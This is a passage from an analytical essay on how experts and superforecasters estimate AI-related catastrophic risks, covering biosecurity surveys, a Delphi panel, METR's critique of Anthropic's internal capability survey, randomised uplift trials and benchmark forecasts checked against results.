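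The experts and superforecasters all estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the experts' median rose to 1.5%. It rose by a similar amount for some of the other capabilities, and the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

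The experts' median estimate was 1.25% for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law required firms that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. If these estimates are right, the safeguards would remove almost 90% of the added risk.

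As with biological attacks in general, the historical record can't show which of these figures is right, because three decades without such an epidemic would be unsurprising under any of them.

The phrase "the median expert" can also mislead, because the expert who gives the median answer may change from one question to the next. The table illustrates this with three imaginary experts.

| | Baseline | If AI passes the virology test |
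|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Expert C | 5% | 5% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The median rises fivefold even though two of the three experts think the test makes no difference and the third thinks it multiplies the risk by 150. The Institute's experts probably didn't split like this, but readers can't rule it out from the two medians without also knowing how much each expert's own estimate changed.

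### The spread behind a median of 0.3%

A later survey by the Institute shows how much disagreement a median can hide. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Their question about 2028 was nearly the same, except that an outbreak costing $1 trillion also counted. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more.

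These quartiles differ by a factor of 200, and half of the forecasters gave estimates at or outside them. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, an annual probability of 0.005% means five expected deaths a year, 0.3% means 300 and 1% means 1,000. A modeller who uses the mean instead of the median could get a much higher figure. If only five of the 77 forecasters had said 10%, they would have contributed 0.65 percentage points to the mean, more than twice the median.

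Some of the disagreement may be about past events and have little to do with AI. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, so forecasters who believe that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory have a recent example to start from, unlike those who believe it came from an animal market.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after learning that the novices in the trial had done worse than most forecasters expected. Of these 65, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of forecasts became much narrower. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial results and to seeing one another's forecasts, but the forecasters received both, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

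Written reasons could help to explain a 200-fold difference, but in biosecurity a detailed explanation of why an attack would succeed may also serve as instructions for one. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers of the Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity therefore left catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked about these risks only in surveys before and after it, without rationales. This was prudent, but it removed the best way to find out whether two forecasters had the same event in mind.

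### What a conditional forecast says about cause

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another has happened. For the 1.5% forecast, the experts had to picture a world in which AI passed the virology test by early 2026, and that world probably differs from the expected one in other ways. AI progress would have been faster in general, so criminals might also have better planning tools and defenders better vaccines. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore doesn't show that giving a model the virology skill would by itself multiply the danger by five.

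A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. An expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress will be fast, in which case the yearly risk of an epidemic will be 1.2%, and an 80% chance that it will be slow, in which case the risk will be 0.1%. The baseline is then

0.2 × 1.2% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.32%

The expert also thinks AI will pass the test in 90% of fast worlds and 10% of slow ones. If it does pass, the chance of being in a fast world rises from 20% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, and the forecast becomes

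0.69 × 1.2% + 0.31 × 0.1% = 0.86%

The forecast has almost tripled, although this expert believes that the skill tested adds nothing to the risk. The expert treats a pass only as a sign of the kind of world they are in, and so believes that a regulator who forced developers to remove the skill would not reduce the risk.

A conditional forecast is still useful as a warning, because a model passing a test can indicate higher risk even if the tested capability doesn't cause it. But deciding which capability to restrict requires a causal estimate, and survey organisers can get closer to one by asking about the effect of an action. They might describe two versions of a model, identical except that one refuses virology questions, and ask how the risk would differ if a coin toss decided which one the company released.

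Forecasts about safeguards have the same weakness. Governments might make DNA screening compulsory because terrorists had nearly succeeded, in which case the law would be a sign of unusual danger. An expert who took this into account would give a higher estimate of risk with the law in place, which would make the law look less useful than it is.

Organisers can check whether an expert's conditional forecasts are consistent. The baseline must equal the average of the forecasts with and without the capability, weighted by how likely the capability is. An expert who forecasts 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can therefore give the capability at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The median forecasts pass this check easily, because most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

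How estimates should change once the condition is met is less clear. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. An expert who learned this and nothing else relevant should move from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet Parry and colleagues began work on their survey in August 2025 or later, and their forecasters still gave a median of 0.3%. These forecasters were a different group, and some may not have heard of the result, while others may have expected safeguards to limit the risk. People may also react more strongly to a capability in a hypothetical question than to the same capability once it exists. Whatever the reason, a modeller who switched to 1.5% as soon as a model matched the virologists would have been using a higher figure than the new panel's median.

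Parry and colleagues tied their own conditional questions to something easier to measure, the result of repeating a laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast for the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI help succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did (compared with 5% of novices without AI), and 1.3% if half did. So a fivefold increase in novices' success went with roughly a doubling of the forecast risk. This is plausible, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and accidents in professional laboratories don't depend on novices.

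### A Delphi study with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from loss of privacy to weapons. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all three, a good result for such a long questionnaire.

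The researchers recruited participants through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the people who rated each risk may have been those most concerned about it. Each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings, so the figure of 272 overstates the number of opinions behind any one estimate.

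The field is also small. Many of the paper's contributing authors served on the panel, and the paper's authors include Malcolm Murray, Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, who also wrote the main papers on AI risk modelling. Agreement between this panel and those modellers would therefore be weaker confirmation than it seems.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons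 and cyberattacks. With cost-effective countermeasures, the experts put both at about 12%, but they put no risk below 5%.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Treating a million deaths as equal to $100 billion values each life at $100,000, far less than governments usually assume when they decide whether a safety measure is worth paying for. $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. An expert who gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, the panel's average, might have been thinking of bad investments rather than mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

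They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when a pilot showed that some risks already cost more than that each year. But they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose.

The answer format may also have raised the figures. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might start from 20 for each, and the panel's highest average for a catastrophe is 21.5. This could easily be a coincidence. The data are public, so it would be simple to count how many respondents gave nearly equal shares.

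### Adding up 18 catastrophes

If the 18 risks each have a 10% chance of catastrophe and are independent, the chance that at least one occurs by late 2030 is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

Few experts are likely to believe this. Saeri and colleagues warn against such a conclusion, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

The categories also overlap. If criminals used AI to design a pathogen that killed a million people, the event would fall under weapons and cyberattacks, and arguably under dangerous capabilities too. If the developer had rushed the model's release to beat a rival, the epidemic might also count under competitive dynamics, which is a cause of disasters more than a type of disaster. One epidemic would then account for three of the 18 catastrophes. In the extreme case where the risks formed three independent groups of six, and all six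 in a group always occurred together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 27%.

The panel's averages allow almost any total above 21.5%, since the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the highest single estimate. A total near 21.5% would mean that most of the categories describe the same few disasters, which would make ranking them less useful than it appears. A total near 85% would be an extraordinary forecast, and worth asking about directly. Organisers could have asked every participant for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030, then had them compare the answer with their separate estimates if the two didn't fit. Because each expert rated only some of the risks, the published averages can't show whether any individual was inconsistent.

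Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that the panellists were risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasts. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-management systems, and call for urgent action. These positions are in some tension, because an engineer who compares a failure rate with a legal limit needs the rate to be roughly right. The limits in other industries also don't usually treat financial losses and mass deaths as the same event. The study adequately supports the weaker claim that many people who work on AI risk are seriously worried, most of all about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangerous capabilities.

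News coverage lost even more of the detail. The full headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) says that one in five think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. This misreports the experts' average probability as a share of the experts. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone answered about 21.5%, or that about a fifth were certain and the rest saw no danger. The panel was also estimating the chance of catastrophic harm, not whether AI would have the capabilities at all.

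### Why the surveys' numbers can't be compared

The questions in the table have little in common, so the gap between 0.3% in one study and 21% in another does not show that AI specialists are 70 times as worried as biologists.

| | Boddie and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Biological attack affecting at least 100 people | Human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 | Harm from AI: over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society |
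| Does AI have to be involved? | No | No | Yes |
| Period | Ten years | One year (2028) | Five years, to September 2030 |
| Published figure | Range of 1–100% | Median of 0.3% | Mean of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks |

Only the difference in time period is easy to correct. A yearly risk of 0.3% comes to 1.5% over five years, and a yearly risk of 1.5% comes to about 7%. The difference between medians and means could also be large. In the survey of AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median. If the same ratio held for the Delphi panel, a mean of 21% would correspond to a median of between 6% and 7%.

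Two differences remain. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is ten times higher than the Institute's, which should lower the estimate, but its category also covers cyberattacks, conventional weapons and purely financial losses, which should raise it. No formula can correct for these differences, because nobody knows how much of their 21% the experts assigned to epidemics.

Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent, within an order of magnitude, with estimates from forecasting platforms. That allows for a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%. They also mention tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for disasters that kill 800 million people. Asking one group of experts both sets of questions would be much more informative than comparing separate groups, because it would show whether the gap comes from the people or from the wording.

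### Asking the people who built the model

For some questions about capability, developers ask a much narrower group, their own staff. Anthropic does this to judge whether a model could automate AI research, which might speed up progress so much that no one could keep it safe. Anthropic describes how it tested its models in documents called system cards. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* both have a section on an internal survey of model use, after a series of automated tests of research skills.

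When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models were scoring so well on most of the automated tests that the results could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, saw the survey questions and summaries of what happened afterwards. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail.

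The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 employees gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

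An employee who thought there was a 45% chance and one who thought there was a 0.1% chance would both have chosen the lowest answer. Even if every employee had chosen it, that could not support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write any percentage.

The follow-up had a different flaw, because it covered only people who had given high answers. If four people misread the question, two answering too high and two too low, talking only to the two with high answers corrects half of the mistakes and makes the model look safer. For this reason, IDEA facilitators ask the people with the highest and lowest answers to explain them. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries, and it noted that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation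 than on a form.

Respondents could also take hints from the survey's wording. Its title named the threshold, and its opening line stated that the answers would help to rule it in or out. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which METR thought could anchor people towards understating what the model could do.

Sixteen is also a small sample. If 15 randomly chosen employees had all said the model did not meet the threshold, up to 18% of the whole staff could still have thought it did, at 95% confidence. Finding more people shouldn't be difficult, since Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for a separate study of how they use Claude at work.

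Employees also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic says that if it becomes less confident that a model falls short of the threshold, it will have to write more comprehensive risk reports. That means more work and possibly a delay, and many employees gain financially when the company does well. The bias may be unconscious, and it may not always favour the company, because some people join a developer out of worry about AI and may be quick to see danger. But a survey that determines whether its organisers face extra obligations needs more protection against bias than an ordinary one.

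Developers still have good reason to ask their staff. The threshold refers to the staff's own job, and they have tried to use the model for it. They know that a researcher has to notice when an experiment has failed without obvious signs and decide which ideas to drop, and few automated tests cover these skills. Before release, hardly anyone outside the company has used the model. An outside panel might be more neutral, but it would have to guess what the job involves and what the model can do.

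Experience with a model doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its effects. METR based its doubts partly on its own randomised trial of AI coding tools, in which experienced programmers believed the tools had made them faster when they had actually become slower. It was especially sceptical of employees' estimates of the most a model could achieve with better software, which they may have had little time to explore. METR therefore wanted Anthropic to report how long the survey participants had used the model and with what kind of access.

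METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for reasons largely separate from the survey. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. A company deciding before release would have had neither kind of evidence. METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it removed nothing.

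A developer could make such surveys much more informative by asking for predictions it can check, rather than asking whether a model could replace a junior colleague. It could pick 20 projects that junior researchers completed last year, ask each employee how likely the model is to finish each one to the same standard, and then have the model attempt them. An outside body could collect the answers anonymously. After two or three models, the company would know which of its staff tend to overrate or underrate new models, and by how much.

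## Forecasts checked against results

Some of the experts' forecasts about AI can now be checked against results. Several concerned things that affect the probability of a catastrophe, such as when a model would match virologists on a test or how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory, though none asked for that probability itself. Results from 2025 suggested that AI was reaching high test scores sooner than experts expected but giving people less practical help than they expected. Since then, test scores have mostly continued to exceed forecasts, but several measures of practical use have exceeded them too.

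### A virology test passed years early

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and bioweapons expected that AI would not match the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test, until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey. By then, AI could probably also give strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats, another capability on the Institute's list.

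The same experts had forecast that the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. A government that timed its safeguards by their forecasts would have been at least five years late. But the early result shows only that the experts got the date wrong, and their estimate of the risk once AI passes the test may still be right.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

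Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to measure the gap between solving problems on a screen and producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and worked without guidance. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

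Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the outcome before anyone knew it. The table gives their median forecasts, the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial, and the results.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
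| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group overestimated the novices, and so did the researchers, who had consulted experts and run pilot tests.

The results rest on only four successes with AI and five without. Four successes out of 77 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the median forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' forecast of 16% were both too high. Five out of 76 are compatible with a rate of up to about 15%, so the forecast of 12% for people without AI may have been about right.

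It is harder to tell whether the forecasters overestimated AI's relative effect. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The virologists mostly misjudged how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because they had forgotten how much a beginner doesn't know. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third. Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the data from all the tasks and estimated almost the same increase, a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. A modeller who had a measured baseline and needed only the proportional uplift would therefore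 have done better with the virologists' forecast than with that of the superforecasters, who expected a doubling. The virologists' accuracy on uplift may be luck, since the ratio of two medians isn't any one person's forecast.

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but the statistical evidence that the groups differed is weak. When Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.) When they compared superforecasters with the two groups of experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of the four is below the usual threshold of 0.05. They also resampled the forecasters at random many times, and superforecasters gave the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the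 samples.

The 15 most accurate people across 12 questions about the trial were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time if group made no difference. However, all 12 questions concerned one trial, in which novices did much worse than expected at the harder tasks, so anyone inclined to give low numbers would have had an advantage on several questions at once.

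The trial's secondary results are more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and the group with AI was about six days quicker. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These leads aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who gets further at one step has a better chance of reaching the next. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

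During the trial, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with it became less confident that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models gave plausible instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a novice could not easily recognise.

The trial doesn't show what a skilled attacker could do with the same models, or what a novice could do with better ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models specialised for biology make fewer errors and novices' ability to get help from AI is likely to change. They also suggest participants may have needed more than their four hours of training to use the models well.

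Learning the results lowered the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the median among the 15 most accurate forecasters from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The forecasters then predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of their answers ran only from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the result would fall in that range only if exactly five succeeded, which would happen less than one time in five even if the true rate were 7%. The narrow range shows how closely the forecasters agreed after seeing the first result, but it is a poor guide to how predictable the next result is.

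### Programmers who thought they were faster

Software developers made a similar mistake about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 experienced developers. They completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

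Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%. The researchers also asked 34 economics experts, who predicted 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%.

They were otherwise quite good at forecasting. Their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they predicted the opposite of AI's actual effect. An organiser who had tested them on predicting completion times would have correctly concluded that they knew their work, and would have had good reason to trust their estimate of AI's effect.

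Becker and colleagues point out that the developers knew their projects unusually well and that AI might help more with unfamiliar code. Newer models might also help more, and METR (2026) soon found some evidence that they did. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

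METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. But in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the new data suggest that recent models materially speed up developers.

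The developers' forecast of a 24% saving was therefore wrong for the models they used in early 2025, but it was close to the estimate for some of the same developers using later models, so the forecast may have been only about a year early.

Self-reports remain a poor measure of how much AI helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people said AI made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

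### Test scores across several surveys

There is more evidence about forecasts of benchmark results. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters in 2022 and included 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across these four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%.

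Superforecasters came closest in the laboratory trial but did worst on these benchmarks. A general expectation of slow change could explain both results, since it makes forecasts more accurate when novices struggle but less accurate when models improve quickly. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

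Participants didn't always underestimate technology. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount, and the domain experts' was 60 times.

Some forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been accurate. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked readers to predict end-of-year scores, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

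| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

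Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The largest miss was on Cybench, which SaferAI used in its panels on cyberattacks. Some respondents had expected developers to avoid publishing a high hacking score because it would attract scrutiny.

These forecasters were not typical. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. They also forecast only one year ahead, and while the survey was open the organisers added the results of o3, which had scored 24% on FrontierMath. Their success suggests that people who follow AI closely can extend a recent trend by a year, but it doesn't show that they could have predicted the same scores three years earlier.

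Newer evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Spread evenly over the 15 years, the experts' 60% comes to only about four percentage points a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

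Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compares several other forecasts with results. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most panellists expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

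Readers surveyed by the AI Digest correctly predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score almost a year in advance, while most LEAP panellists later expected a lower score for the end of 2026. Whether "experts underestimated AI" therefore depends on which experts are asked. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so the article is weaker evidence than a count of every resolved LEAP question would be.

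### Does practical help lag behind?

The two randomised trials support the idea that experts expect practical help too early, but both tested models from the first eight months of 2025. Wider measures of AI use, however, have risen faster than forecasters expected. Most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

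The AI Digest's readers also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey may have contributed to the error by giving a baseline of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling gives $14.1 billion from the supplied baseline and $19.2 billion from the correct one. The outdated baseline therefore explains only part of the error, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

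Revenue and use are imperfect measures of how much a tool helps, because people will pay for one that they mistakenly think makes them faster. By those measures, METR's first group of developers would have counted as satisfied users. According to Todd, forecasters who expected little effect on economic output and employment have so far been right, so practical effects may still be missing in one area even though they arrived sooner than people expected in another.

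Forecasts about AI and biology seem to have erred in both directions. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI treats this as a case where forecasters underestimated how much AI helps people with basic training. In the laboratory trial of the same year, forecasters overestimated how well novices would do with AI.

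The two questions had different kinds of outcome. OpenAI's rating is the company's judgement about what its model might enable, while the trial measured how many people finished a set of tasks. A developer can reasonably raise its rating before anyone has shown that novices succeed more often, because waiting for proof would defeat the rating's purpose. But someone who treats both as measurements of "biological uplift" could use either one to argue that experts are too worried or too relaxed.

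Experts have tended to expect high test scores later than they arrived, especially when forecasting more than a year ahead. There is much less evidence that they expect practical help too early, and it may already be out of date. Even for test scores, there is less evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests, because the same general progress raises scores on most of them together. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would continue. It did, and many forecasts were too low, but many of the same forecasts might have been too high if it had stopped.

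### Why ten quiet years settle almost nothing

Outcomes provide far less help with the probability of an epidemic. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, and ten years pass without one. The first expert gave this a probability of 97.0% and the second 86.0%, so the evidence favours the first by

0.997¹⁰ ÷ 0.985¹⁰ = 1.13 to 1

Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely would now favour 0.3% by 53% to 47%. If the forecasts are for 2028 alone, a year without an epidemic favours 0.3% by only 1.01 to 1.

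To reach 20 to 1, a reasonable standard for strong evidence, the number of years without an epidemic would have to be

ln 20 ÷ ln(0.997 ÷ 0.985) = 247

Even if the lower figure were correct, such a long quiet period would be slightly less likely than not, because at 0.3% a year the chance of at least one epidemic in 247 years is about 52%. A single epidemic would favour the 1.5% forecast over the 0.3% forecast by 5 to 1, which would offset the evidence from about 130 quiet years.

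Larger disagreements can take just as long to resolve. The lower and upper quartiles of Parry and colleagues' original forecasts were 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold difference, but it would take 300 years without an event to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The strength of the evidence from such years depends on the difference in percentage points, which is small in both cases.

These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant. New models, safeguards and laboratory methods will change it long before anyone has collected 250 years of data, so the evidence would concern an outdated level of risk.

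### What accuracy on related questions can support

Researchers could learn faster by collecting forecasts of many different rare events. Observing 25 unrelated dangers for ten years provides as many years of evidence as observing one danger for 250. An expert who gives each danger a yearly probability of 1.5% expects about four events in that decade. If the true rate is 0.3%, there will probably be one or none, and that low count would suggest that the expert exaggerates rare dangers in general. The expert might still be right about a particular danger, such as epidemics.

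A good overall record can hide this kind of difference between subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An assessor therefore needs a forecasting record from the relevant area, which may contain very few results.

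Selecting forecasters by their short-term accuracy hasn't resolved the disagreement about catastrophe either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters still disagreed widely about outbreak risk, and the middle half of their initial answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

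Accuracy on ordinary questions might not carry over to questions about cause, such as how much a safeguard reduces risk. Alexander describes a way to test this for AI forecasters that could also work for people. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can repeat this many times to learn the decision's true effect and compare it with the forecast. Skill at causal questions in the game might not transfer to biosecurity, but poor forecasts in the game would be a useful warning.

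The record of past forecasts is most useful for correcting particular inputs to a risk model. If experts expect an AI model to pass a dangerous-capability test in five years, an assessor should also calculate the risk as if it could pass next year. Trial data on how often unaided novices succeed should replace virologists' estimates of that rate, though their estimates of the proportional uplift may still be worth using.

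Suppose an expert estimates a yearly epidemic risk of 1.5% by assuming one attempted attack a year, a 10% chance that the attackers make the pathogen, and a 15% chance that it then causes an epidemic. If good laboratory evidence shows that the chance of making it is 2%, the estimate can be corrected to 0.3% without waiting 250 years for results. But if there are really five attempts a year, the risk is 1.5% after all, and better laboratory trials won't reveal that the expert assumed too few attempts.

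## Panels simulated with language models

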